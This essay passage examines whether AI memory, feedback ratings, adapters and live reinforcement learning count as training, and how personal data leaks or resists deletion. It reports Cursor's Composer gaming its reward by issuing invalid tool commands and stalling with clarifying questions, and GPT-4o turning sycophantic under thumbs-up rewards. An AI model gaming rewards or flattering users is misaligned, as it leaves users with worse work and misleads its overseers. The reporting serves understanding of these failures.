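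Training a model's weights on a person's texts can also damage its other abilities. *From Retrieval to Weights* reviews earlier findings that low-rank adapters learn less new material than full fine-tuning but disrupt the model's existing behaviour less. Continued training on a narrow set of texts, with no general material mixed in, is known to sometimes make models worse at following instructions. An adapter trained on two years of Ana's recipe requests might make the assistant worse at drafting her emails, while a one-line note about her diet is unlikely to.

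A separate training run for every customer is also slow. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork*, call this impractical for services with millions of users whose preferences keep changing. They instead use another network to generate each customer's adapter without a separate training run.

### Adapters generated from a text

A network that produces the weights of another network is called a hypernetwork. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, built one that reads a document and produces a LoRA adapter containing its information. To see what it does, it helps to start with the slower method that it imitates, context distillation. A language model first answers a set of questions with the document in its context. An adapter then learns to give the same answers without the document. In symbols, training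 looks for the change Δ that minimises

KL( p(y | x, c, θ) ‖ p(y | x, θ + Δ) )

where c is the document, x a question and y an answer. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and it is zero when they are identical. The left side is the original model with the document, and the right side is the adapted model without it.

Distilling one short document this way took more than 100 seconds. Charakorn and colleagues therefore trained a hypernetwork on many documents, with questions and answers for each, until it could produce an adapter from a new document in a single pass, which takes less than a second. On SQuAD, a standard test of reading comprehension, a small model with the generated adapter and no document scored 82.5 per cent as high as the same model with the document in its context. With an adapter, the model also found a four-digit number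 in texts of up to about 40,000 tokens, five times as much as it could read directly. The researchers suspect that an adapted model may treat every later question as being about the document. For example, if Ana's assistant had taken in a letter from her clinic this way, it might mention her kidneys when she asked about car insurance.

The method also works at a much larger scale. In *Internalizer*, Devine, Ryan and colleagues (2026) generated adapters for DeepSeek v4 Flash, a 284-billion-parameter model, from documents of up to 4,096 tokens. On documents new to the hypernetwork, the model chose the correct next token 84.9 per cent of the time with an adapter and 63.4 per cent without one. This test is easier than writing out the document from memory, because it supplies the correct earlier tokens at every step. The 63.4 per cent shows how often the next token can be guessed without the adapter.

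Generated adapters raise the same question as *WASP* did, whether producing weights from someone's text is the same as fitting weights to it. It makes more sense for the weights test to count both as training than to count only fitting. When the hypernetwork processes Ana's history, no algorithm computes a loss on her words or takes a gradient step, so on a strict reading of the test the company has not trained on her data. But Charakorn and colleagues designed their hypernetwork to reproduce the outcome of training, and Ana would end up with the same kind of file. Under the strict reading, a company could escape a promise not to train by switching to a faster way of getting the same result.

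The hypernetwork also has to be trained on people's data. Tan and colleagues trained theirs on the histories of many users. It turned each person's earlier activity into an adapter, and the training rewarded adapters that helped predict what that person did next. Training on a wider variety of people improved the results, but adding more people hardly did. A company that offered every customer an instant personal adapter would probably first have trained a shared network on some customers' histories, which counts as training under all three tests. Even if only Ana used her adapter, her history might also have helped train the network that produces everyone else's.

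Consumer assistants do not seem to use any of these methods yet. According to their makers' descriptions, the memory features of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot all work by giving text to a model whose weights stay fixed. The results above come from research models and public benchmarks, and Devine and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that, before their own work, researchers had demonstrated text-to-adapter methods only on small models and academic tests. A product could still use adapters without announcing it, and users would not be able to tell from its answers.

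### Agents that learn by editing text

Other researchers have done the opposite, replacing weight updates with edits to a text. *Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025), by the Youtu-Agent Team at the Chinese company Tencent, adapts a common form of reinforcement learning in which a model answers the same question several times, a program scores the answers, and an algorithm changes the weights to make the better ones more likely. The Tencent version keeps the repeated answers and the scores but leaves the weights unchanged.

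In each round, the model first attempts a problem five times. If some attempts succeed and others fail, it summarises each one, works out why some succeeded, and writes a short lesson in plain language. It then adds lessons to a library, improves or deletes old ones, or leaves the library unchanged. The whole library is included in the model's context in the next round.

The team ran three rounds on 100 mathematics problems with DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, a 671-billion-parameter model that could also run code. The learning cost about 18 dollars. They then tested the model on the AIME, a difficult American school competition. The model's score rose from 80.0 to 82.7 per cent on the 2024 problems and from 67.9 to 73.3 per cent on the 2025 problems. With 30 problems a year, that is roughly one more correct answer for 2024 and between one and two more for 2025, though each score is an average over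 32 runs.

Those gains are modest, but they appear to come from the practice. When the team had the model write the same number of lessons without trying any problems, the scores fell slightly, to 79.8 and 67.3. The lessons helped only a little when the model had no correct answers to learn from. The team also notes that fine-tuned models with 32 billion parameters scored lower after training that cost $10,000 or more. But the large model beat them before it had learned any lessons, so that comparison is less informative than it looks. The method also seems to need a capable model. On a web-search test, a smaller one got slightly worse on its first attempts.

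The paper calls its method "training-free", yet it also calls the 100 problems a training set and counts passes through them in epochs, the usual unit of a training run. Both choices are defensible, so the word "training" does little to settle the question. Under the weights test, the method is not training, because no weights change. It does count as training under the behaviour test, and more clearly than a note about Ana's diet does, because the lessons are general and improve answers to problems the system has never seen.

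The library affects users differently depending on who shares it. Suppose an assistant gets a recipe wrong for Ana several times before getting it right, then writes down: "When a user mentions kidney disease, check the potassium in every ingredient." If the lesson stays in her account, it works like any other memory. But the company could also add it to the instructions that every user's assistant receives. Ana's conversations would then have improved the product for everyone, much as fine-tuning the shared model on them would, and the company could still truthfully say that it had not changed any weights.

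### The same behaviour from text and from weights

Suppose one company stores the sentence "Ana has kidney disease and needs meals low in potassium" and adds it to the context of each conversation. Another company uses a hypernetwork to turn the same sentence into an adapter, which it attaches whenever Ana writes, and leaves the sentence out of the context. If the conversion were perfect, both assistants would assign the same probability to every possible answer. Charakorn and colleagues define success as a model that behaves as if the text were in its context.

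The weights test gives different results for the two companies because only the rival has turned Ana's data into weights. The behaviour test gives the same result for both companies, as does the purpose test.

In practice the match is imperfect, but the differences don't consistently favour either method. Tan and colleagues compared them directly, with up to 200 test users for each task:

| | User's full history in the context | Adapter trained on the history | Adapter generated by a hypernetwork |
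|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, film tags | 41.3% | 39.1% | 44.2% |
| Accuracy, news categories | 75.0% | 78.1% | 71.6% |
| Accuracy, average of classification tasks | 57.5% | 56.8% | 58.0% |
| Time per answer | 462 ms | 36 ms | 40 ms |

The averages are so close that a company has little reason to choose one method over another for accuracy. It has a much better reason to choose for speed, because a model that has to read someone's whole history before each answer takes more than ten times as long. A short profile in the context would reduce that time considerably. For some material, the adapter even does better than the text it came from. Devine and colleagues cite LatentSkill, a system that turns written instructions for agents into adapters, which outperformed the same instructions in the context. If companies do move personal information from text into weights, the most likely reason is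 that long contexts are slow, and their customers might notice only that the answers came faster.

The weights test does identify a difference that matters to Ana, who can correct a stored sentence but not an adapter. But that difference depends on what the company stores, and it doesn't have to store weights. *vSFT* (2026) points out that a system with a hypernetwork can store and edit its adapters as ordinary text and turn them into weights only when it needs them. A third company could keep the sentence about Ana's kidneys, generate a new adapter from it for each question, and discard the adapter after answering. Ana could correct the sentence, and the next adapter would reflect the correction.

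The weights test groups this third company with the rival that keeps only an adapter. If the objection to weights is that nobody can inspect them, the third company belongs with the one that stores text, because its only lasting record of Ana is a sentence she can read. If the objection is that her data alters the model's computation, it also applies to the company that stores text, since by Dherin and colleagues' formula a sentence in the context has the same effect as a change in the weights.

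## Does rating, editing or accepting an answer train the model?

The assistant suggests a lentil soup, and Ana clicks thumbs-down because lentils are high in potassium. Her click creates a record but doesn't change the model at that moment. The company may just count this record in its statistics or may use it for preference learning, which means training a system to produce more of what people like.

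### From a choice to new weights

Preference learning usually starts from a comparison. Suppose the assistant shows Ana two answers to the same request, the lentil soup and a rice dish with peppers, and she picks the rice. The company gathers many such choices and uses them to train a second network, a reward model. It takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a number, the reward, which should be higher for answers people prefer.

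To turn rewards into predictions about choices, developers commonly use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives the probability that someone prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the two rewards. If they are equal, the predicted preference is 50 per cent. A gap of 1 between them gives 73 per cent and a gap of 2 gives 88 per cent. Only the gap matters, so adding ten to every reward would not change the predictions.

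The reward model learns from Ana's choice much as a language model learns from text. The loss is −log P, where P is the probability the reward model gave to the answer she picked. If it gave both dishes the same reward, the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. The algorithm then adjusts the reward model's weights to raise the rice's reward relative to the soup's. Once the rice's reward is higher by 1, the loss is 0.31. If the soup's reward had been higher by 1 at the start, the reward model would have given Ana's choice a 27 per cent chance. The loss would have been 1.31, and the adjustment would have been larger.

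In the last stage, the developer uses reinforcement learning to train the assistant itself, with the reward model scoring its answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a similar stage for ChatGPT, in which the scores come from several reward signals. Ana takes no part in this stage. A reward model can score answers to prompts she has never seen, which is much cheaper than asking people to rate each one.

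Her choice therefore changes the reward model's weights directly and the assistant's weights indirectly. Under the weights test, it would be a poor defence for a company to say that it never trained the assistant on anything she wrote, because it fit the reward model's weights to her data and built that model only to pass preferences like hers on to the assistant.

### Explicit and implicit feedback

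A thumbs-up, a thumbs-down or a choice between two answers is explicit feedback, because the user means to judge the answer. Implicit feedback is a judgement that the company infers from ordinary behaviour, such as accepting a suggested line of code, editing a draft before sending it, rephrasing a question or leaving. It is far more plentiful, and the company can collect it without interrupting the user.

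It is also easy to misread. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a code editor plugin that records an acceptance when the programmer presses the Tab key. It records a rejection if the programmer makes some other edit or if ten seconds pass without a Tab, even if the programmer only stopped to answer the phone. Similarly, if Ana closes the app right after reading a recipe, she may be cooking it or may have given up.

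Follow-up messages contain more information than a keypress, but researchers disagree about how much a model can learn from them. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied WildChat and LMSYS, two collections of real conversations between people and language models. They tested whether training benefits from using the content of feedback, such as a request for clarification, in addition to whether the feedback was positive or negative. The content helped on a test of short questions but not on a test of longer and more complex ones. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) presents a more optimistic view, based on a method that learns from users' replies and their long-term conversation histories. The method produced clear improvements when the researchers measured results for each user. They trained on a fixed set of conversations and expect larger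 gains from a deployed model that keeps learning from its own users.

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) proposes a way to reduce the noise. The method compares the model's earlier answer with how the model would have written it if it had seen the user's next message, and uses the difference as the training signal. In one example, a user asks for a friendly email to a teammate and then asks for 27 times 4. Because the second request is unrelated to the email, the signal is close to zero, and the method doesn't treat the change of subject as a complaint.

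Learning from Ana's replies puts more of her privacy at risk than learning from her ratings. A thumbs-down reveals only that she disliked an answer. If she writes "I can't eat lentils, I have kidney disease", that explanation makes her feedback useful but also discloses her illness.

### One person's preference or everyone's

The company could keep Ana's dislike of the soup in her own account, as a saved note or in a personal adapter, where it would improve only her own recipes. If the company instead adds her rating to the data for a shared reward model, the rating can affect recipes for people who eat lentils every week. Whether it makes those recipes worse depends on what else the reward model is given. It could learn only that someone disliked lentil soup if it is given just the recipe and the thumbs-down, but with Ana's earlier messages it could learn that lentils are a bad suggestion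 for people with kidney disease. This is the best technical reason for collecting the conversation along with the rating.

Feedback buttons in today's assistants seem to help the shared model more than the person who presses them. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company removes the link between feedback and the user's ID before using it, and doesn't combine it with the user's other conversations. That protects Ana's privacy, but it also means her thumbs-down can't teach Claude about her diet. It may influence a future model for everyone, but her own assistant can still suggest lentils again next week. To change its suggestions, she would have to tell it about her diet in the chat, where the memory feature might save what she said.

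### Training on live use at Cursor

The Tab feature in Cursor's AI code editor predicts what a programmer will do next and suggests it, and the programmer presses Tab to accept. In September 2025, Cursor released a version trained on whether programmers accepted its suggestions. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, explains that the method needs no separate reward model because the programmer's response supplies the reward. Most companies collect feedback for months before they release a new model, but Cursor shortened that cycle to hours.

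In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

If an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and showing nothing 0, the model does better by showing a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above 25 per cent. A suggestion with a 40 per cent chance is worth 0.15 on average, while one with a 10 per cent chance is worth −0.15. Nobody programs this threshold into the model, which learns from the rewards when to show nothing.

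This method requires fresh data because its estimate of which way to move the weights is valid only for suggestions made by the version being trained. After each update, Cursor therefore needs to release the new version to users and collect their reactions. At the time, each round took one and a half to two hours, and the service handled over 400 million requests a day.

The new version made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The main benefit was that programmers saw fewer unwanted suggestions, as the reward encouraged.

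In March 2026, Cursor applied a similar approach to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version, converts the users' responses into rewards, and uses these to adjust all the model's weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if the results are good. In a comparison on live users, the model's edits stayed in the users' code 2.28 per cent more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent, and responses came 10.3 per cent faster. The first two gains are modest, and they reflect much the same reactions that the training rewards, so they are weaker evidence that the code itself got better.

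Composer also learned to earn reward without helping users. Cursor had been discarding training examples with invalid tool commands, so Composer learned to issue such commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a penalty. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the share of responses containing edits was falling and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that such behaviors are easier to catch with real users than in a simulated test, because people with work to finish complain. Still, users were exposed to the behavior they had inadvertently trained until Cursor corrected the reward.

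This speed makes it less reassuring that chatting is not training. The model still doesn't change while it answers, but a user's reaction in the morning can help change the weights that everyone uses by the afternoon. Jackson and colleagues are also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, which would fall somewhere between a personal adapter and a shared model.

Cursor has used the data more broadly in its later models. Its *Introducing Grok 4.5*, from July 2026, describes a model that Cursor trained with SpaceXAI, the AI unit of Elon Musk's SpaceX. The training data included trillions of tokens of Cursor data, among them users' interactions with code and software tools, and Cursor recommends the model for finance and legal work as well as programming. The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor* reports that SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor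 in August, and Bonifacic (2026), in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, reports that the product became Grok Build on 30 November. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* describes reinforcement learning on problems that take many hours and doesn't mention live feedback, so the five-hour cycle may not extend to the newest models.

According to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, the company may train on prompts, code and editor actions when a setting called Privacy Mode is off, and doesn't when it is on. Cursor's *Privacy and data* adds that the mode is on by default for teams. When it is off, a programmer can't use the product normally without giving feedback, since rejecting a bad suggestion is feedback.

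### How thumbs helped make GPT-4o a flatterer

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it noticeably more likely to flatter users, endorse their doubts, fuel anger and urge impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. It first attributed this sycophancy to too much focus on "short-term feedback" (*Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025). In a fuller account, it pointed to an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT.

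OpenAI doesn't rely on a single reward. It combines signals for whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and for whether users like them, and the weight given to each one affects what the model learns. An invented example shows how adding a useful signal can make a model worse. Suppose Ana writes that she feels fine and wants to stop watching her potassium. A frank answer tells her to ask her doctor first, and an agreeable one congratulates her on trusting her body:

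| | Main reward | Thumbs reward | Total, thumbs count half | Total, thumbs count double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank answer | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.15 | 1.6 |
| Agreeable answer | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.0 |

Neither reward changes between the last two columns. The agreeable answer wins in the last one only because thumbs ratings are given more weight. OpenAI believes that something like this happened because the combined changes in its update weakened the primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and user feedback can favour more agreeable responses.

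The thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback was probably not the only cause of the sycophancy. The update also included changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it did so generally.

User reactions also influenced OpenAI's decision to release the update. The company tests new models on a small number of users and compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between answers and usage patterns. Those users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, so it relied on the users' reactions and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

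Using ratings to choose between two finished models doesn't change their weights, so it isn't training under the weights test. But the choice determined how ChatGPT behaved for everyone, including people who had never rated an answer. Under the behaviour test, using ratings to decide which model to release counts as training, while only measuring them does not.

Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI reduced much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions it places in the model's context. On Monday it began replacing the model's weights with those of the earlier version, which took about a day. Sycophancy, whatever its causes, has remained a problem in the industry. In 2026, Anthropic found it in 9 per cent of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, and in 25 per cent of those about relationships, according to a passage that Willison quoted in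 May.

### What a rating can release

Rating an answer may supply training data even if the user has opted out of training. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that people who have opted out can still give feedback, and that if they do, OpenAI may train its models on "the entire conversation associated with that feedback". If Ana mentioned her kidneys in her first message and rated an answer about soup after her twentieth, OpenAI may train on the first message too.

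When a user presses the thumbs up or thumbs down button, Anthropic also stores the whole conversation for up to five years. It may use the feedback to do research, study user behaviour and train models, as the law allows. The stored material includes the user's custom styles and conversation preferences, but not raw content from connected services such as Google Drive, unless the user has copied it into the chat. Removing Ana's email address from the record doesn't remove what she wrote in the conversation, which might include her name or her clinic.

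When Gemini's Keep Activity setting is off, Google doesn't train its models on new chats unless the user sends feedback. That exception can cover more than the rated conversation. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, Google collects the feedback and context that can include the last 24 hours of the user's chats, with any uploads and data from connected apps that they contain. If Ana uploads a photo of her blood test in the morning and rates a recipe in the evening, the photo could go to Google with the rating. Trained reviewers look at the material, and Google keeps reviewed feedback and the related conversations for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account. Gmail data is less of a concern because Google currently makes Workspace apps, including Gmail, unavailable to Gemini when Keep Activity is off.

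### Whether a thumb is permission

The companies have reasonable grounds for wanting context as well as the click. Google says the extra context helps it understand the feedback, and nobody could tell what was wrong with the lentil soup without knowing about Ana's kidneys. Google also says that human review is necessary to find and address the problems people report, and that the law sometimes requires it. OpenAI says that training on users' content makes its models more accurate, more capable and safer, and that it takes steps to reduce the personal information in its training data. Pressing the button is also voluntary, and a user who wants nothing to leave the conversation can ignore it.

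These reasons justify some uses better than others. An engineer investigating a bad recipe needs the request, the answer and any earlier messages that explain the complaint, but rarely needs an unrelated chat, and doesn't need to keep the conversation for five years to fix the problem. The need for context also doesn't settle whether the company may train on the conversation, since a reviewer could read it, correct a safety rule and then delete the conversation.

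The click is even weaker evidence of what Ana wants. She has already switched training off. A thumbs-down ordinarily means "this answer was bad", and it doesn't suggest that she has changed her mind about training on the rest of the conversation. People are also likely to complain when an answer about something important goes wrong, so the conversations collected under the exception may be ones that users particularly want to keep private.

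The same click can be better evidence at Zed, another code editor, which presents rating a response as the way to opt in to helping improve its product. Zed doesn't store conversations that users leave unrated. A Zed user who rates an answer is therefore making a first decision about that conversation, whereas Ana's click at OpenAI overrides a decision she has already made. This holds only if the Zed user knows what the button does. A company could remove most of the doubt by recording the rating alone and asking separately, next to the button, whether the user also wants to send the conversation for training.

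In its privacy notice, Google cites its "legitimate interests" as the legal basis in Europe for using Gemini data, including feedback, to improve its services. This ground in data protection law doesn't require the user to agree. Google relies on consent only for particular features, such as Memory and the use of audio recordings. If a European user with Keep Activity off clicks thumbs up or down, the conversation becomes available for training, but Google doesn't rely on the click as legal consent, so its legal justification is the same whether or not the user sees the click as agreement.

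## Who else can be affected, and can the data be removed?

Suppose Ana regrets mentioning her kidney disease. She may worry that someone else will learn about it, and she may want the company to erase it. The fact could be in a saved memory, a search index of her old chats, an adapter trained for her, or the model weights that all users share.

| | Who could learn the fact | Can Ana inspect it? | Can the company delete it? | How could someone check? |
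|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory entry | People who get into her account, some company staff, anyone the assistant writes to for her | Mostly, as readable text | Yes, if it finds every copy | Search the stored records |
| Search index | The same people | She can read her old chats but not the embeddings | Yes, if it removes both text and embeddings | Search the records and the index |
| Ana's adapter | The same people, and anyone who obtains the file | No | The whole file easily, a single fact only by retraining | Confirm that the file is gone |
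| Shared model | Anyone who uses the model | No | Exactly by retraining, otherwise approximately | No reliable method for outsiders |

The shared model looks worst here, but the table doesn't say how likely each kind of exposure is.

### What trained models give away

Language models memorise some of the text they train on and can later reproduce it. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates that models memorise between 0.1 and 10 per cent of their training sequences. These are averages for particular models, datasets and methods of measurement, so they are a poor guide to whether a model will memorise any one conversation. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), researchers recovered near-verbatim passages of books from commercial models.

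A model can reveal personal details in the same way. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) describes a test of GPT-J-6B, an old open model whose training data included emails from the energy company Enron. In replies to 5,000 prompts, the model produced an average of 374 distinct email addresses from those emails. The researchers checked the addresses against the training data, because a model asked for an email address will usually write something that looks like one, whether or not it is real. However, an address may occur hundreds of times in a mail archive, and models are more likely to memorize repeated text, so the result may not apply to an illness that Ana mentioned only once.

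Repetition makes a large difference to what a model memorises. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models on the same text, but gave one model in each pair additional material such as biographies and chats, with some items repeated up to 256 times. The risk of memorisation depended on how often an item appeared relative to the size of the collection. Models trained on a smaller collection were better at memorising a password that appeared once. Models could also forget sensitive text that they saw early in training and never again. The researchers therefore recommend diluting sensitive data in a large collection and placing it early in training.

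Fine-tuning on users' conversations does the opposite on both counts, since the dataset is small and comes last. Results from pretraining may not carry over exactly, but researchers have directly shown that fine-tuned models can leak their training data. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, fine-tuned models on small sets of medical and legal conversations containing invented personal details. They could then reconstruct details such as a named person's email address, city or date of birth. They needed the probabilities the model gave to each token, which an ordinary chat window doesn't show. They were also substantially more successful when they already knew something about the person, such as the symptoms discussed. If Ana's conversations went into a set like this, an acquaintance who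 knew she had been unwell could learn about her more easily than a stranger could.

Adapters can also hold exact facts. In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to train models on invented details of 400 people, and the models reproduced every answer word for word. Keeping the main weights fixed therefore doesn't prevent memorisation. However, the researchers wanted the models to memorise the data, so the result doesn't show how much an ordinary personal adapter would retain.

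### What memories and search indexes give away

The saved note about Ana's illness is kept separate from other people's data. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT may also use the name on the account when it draws on past chats. Someone who opened Ana's memory would therefore learn exactly which illness it is and that Ana has it, while a sentence that a shared model happened to reproduce might not include a name.

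Assistants do not reliably keep such information private. In *PrivacyBench* (2025), assistants that used retrieval disclosed a user's secrets in 15.8 per cent of conversations aimed at those secrets. The rate ranged from 6.3 per cent for GPT-5-Nano to 26.6 per cent for Gemini-2.5-Flash. Newer models may disclose less. But the search retrieved documents containing secrets 62.8 per cent of the time, and the secrets then stayed private only if the model left them out of its answer.

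Storing less text can help. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, planted random codes in long chat histories and measured how often an agent revealed them. When the memory held the user's original messages, two models revealed the codes in 73 and 70 per cent of attempts. When it held only summaries of key personal facts, the rates fell to 29 and 28 per cent, while accuracy on questions answered from memory fell by only about five percentage points. Ana would probably benefit much less, because a summary of key personal facts is more likely to include a kidney disease than a random code.

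An assistant's answer can also reveal a memory without mentioning it. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers could sometimes infer, better than by guessing, that a particular memory had been in the context, even though the answer never referred to it. If Ana shared a week's meal plan with no bananas, potatoes or tomatoes, a nurse might similarly infer what the assistant had remembered about her.

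Memory may lead people to reveal more about themselves. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) reports that by the later sessions of a long series, agents with memory were more helpful and coherent than agents without it, but also leaked more about their users, in every model tested. The researchers attribute the later gap in leakage to what users said rather than how much they said. In a pilot, they also told eight people not to state any of the personal attributes under study. For every participant, more of these attributes first became inferable with memory on than with it off. Eight people are too few to estimate the size of the effect, but Ana could plausibly be more willing to discuss her blood tests with an assistant that already knows about her kidneys.

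If Ana mentioned a fact only once, the assistant's memory is probably a greater risk than the shared model. A relative who borrows her phone could learn the fact by asking the assistant what she can eat. The assistant could also reveal it when writing to other people for her. *Authorization Before Context* (Liu, 2026) proposes preventing this by using a memory only in front of people who were present when the assistant recorded it. The shared model becomes the greater risk when a detail appears often in the training data or enters a small fine-tuning set, because any user might then extract it and the company can't easily remove it.

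### Deleting a record and its copies

A company can erase a stored sentence completely, provided it finds every copy. ChatGPT leaves much of that search to the user. According to OpenAI, deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a memory saved from it, and deleting the memory leaves the chat in place. To remove her illness, Ana may have to do all of the following:

- delete the saved memory
- delete the chat where she first mentioned the disease, and any other chats that mention it, including archived ones
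- remove it from the memory summary
- delete files that contain it, such as a letter from her clinic
- disconnect any app that contains it, such as Gmail

Some of the other controls don't delete existing data. "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to the fact less but leaves the source in place. Ana's chats remain when she turns memory off, and ChatGPT may create new memories from them if she turns it back on. Disconnecting Gmail stops future access, but conversations that already used her emails remain.

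Deletion also takes time. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a deleted chat disappears from view immediately, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days unless it has already been de-identified. OpenAI may also keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging. OpenAI's *How do I delete files I upload?* adds that file content used in a conversation stays accessible as long as the conversation exists. If Ana deleted the clinic's letter but kept the chat about it, the passage used in that chat could still be accessible.

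The memory software makes copies of its own. Ding and colleagues write that deletion in many agents only changes what can be retrieved, so a record can disappear from one index while summaries and embeddings made from it survive. Chen and colleagues measured this with their planted codes. When they deleted only the original message, the agent could still reveal the code from a summary in about 20 per cent of 50 cases, the same rate as when they deleted nothing. When they also rewrote, removed or redacted the summary, the rate fell to zero. A company can solve this problem if its software tracks which summaries came from which messages.

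Asking the assistant to forget is much less reliable than using a delete button. In *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave six memory systems 135 requests to forget. A system passed a request only if it forgot the information, resisted attempts to draw it out and kept unrelated memories intact. The best system passed two of the 135 requests (1.5 per cent), and most passed none.

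That is a severe standard, and the conversations were synthetic. The systems were also developers' tools, so the result doesn't directly apply to ChatGPT or Claude. But the tested systems did badly on easier measures too. When the researchers asked about facts the systems had been told to forget, the best system had forgotten them about 41 per cent of the time. In most systems, a request to forget changed nothing in the store. One treated the request like any other message and saved it, so "forget that I have kidney disease" would have become another record of the disease. Another, LangMem, sometimes deleted too much, including a user's street address that nobody had asked it to forget.

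Even if the company deletes every copy of the sentence, other messages may imply the same fact. In *MemCut*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote 456 secrets into long conversations, along with ordinary messages that implied each secret only when combined. They deleted the message that stated the secret and showed a language model the relevant records that remained. The model could still pick out the secret in 85 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the memory system and the model. When the researchers deleted ten more messages chosen by a language model, the success rate fell to between 39 and 76 per cent. On average, deleting the right three messages would have been enough, but the software often failed to find them.

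The researchers designed these secrets to leave traces elsewhere in a user's history, so the figures don't apply to every fact someone might delete. But a chronic illness tends to leave such traces too. Ana's history might include a question about potassium in beans, an appointment at a renal clinic and a complaint about a restricted diet. To remove the evidence of her disease, she might have to delete many of the conversations that make the assistant useful to her.

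### Removing one person from the weights

A company can't find Ana's contribution in a shared model and subtract it, because each step of training depends on the steps before it. Suppose a model has a single weight that starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each training example. Ana's example is 4 and the next person's is 6, so the weight goes from 0 to 2, then from 2 to 4. Subtracting Ana's step of 2 leaves 2, but without her example the weight would have gone from 0 to 3. Her step reduced the next one from 3 to 2, and in a real model it would affect every later step across billions of weights.

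To remove her influence exactly, the company has to go back to a version of the model that wasn't trained on her data and retrain from there without it. If her conversation was only in the fine-tuning data, the company can start from the saved pretrained model and avoid repeating months of pretraining. Even so, repeating the fine-tuning for every deletion request would be impractical for a service with millions of users.

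Companies can more easily leave someone's data out of the next model than remove it from an existing one. Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* explains that when users switch training off, the company stops using both their new chats and their stored old ones in future training runs. The data remains in runs that have already started and in models that have already been trained. If Anthropic's safety classifiers flag a conversation, the company may still use it for safety research and to improve its safety models. If Ana switched training off today, a model that had already learned from her chats would keep what it had learned until Anthropic retired it.

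Machine unlearning tries to avoid this wait by adjusting an existing model until it behaves as if it had never seen the data. One simple method, gradient ascent, reverses the sign in the training formula:

θ_new = θ_old + η∇L(θ_old)

Gradient ascent raises the loss on the text the model should forget, whereas training lowered it. But the model also uses the same weights for other tasks. In *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026), gradient ascent reduced the usefulness score of all three models tested to zero. More careful methods also penalize the model for getting worse at other text. Of the seven methods compared, only Lizzo and Heck's own passed a standard test of forgetting in English.

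A model can pass such a test and still retain the information. Lizzo and Heck made a version of Llama 3 forget facts about fictional authors in English. The model also passed the test in Spanish, Italian and Hindi written in Latin letters, but failed in Hindi written in its own script. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) similarly criticizes tests that ask only straightforward questions, because a model that passes them may still reveal the information to someone who asks more deviously.

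Hu and colleagues applied five unlearning methods to their invented personal details, then used full access to the model's weights to check whether the information remained. They recovered about 97 per cent of the information in a set of postcodes that one method seemed to have erased completely. The model answered questions about the postcodes with nonsense, but the method had made the correct characters so improbable that the auditors could identify them by their low probability. When the researchers trained a model without the postcodes, the same audit did no better than chance.

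The postcode test covered only five people, and the auditors knew what kind of information they were looking for. An ordinary chatbot user couldn't repeat it. Another of the five methods, negative preference optimization, resisted recovery considerably better, although a more thorough search still got closer to the true postcodes than random guessing did. Settings that resisted recovery often made the model substantially worse at everything else. So unlearning might well keep Ana's illness out of ordinary conversations, but the company couldn't honestly tell her that the model no longer contained it.

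### Checking that the data is gone

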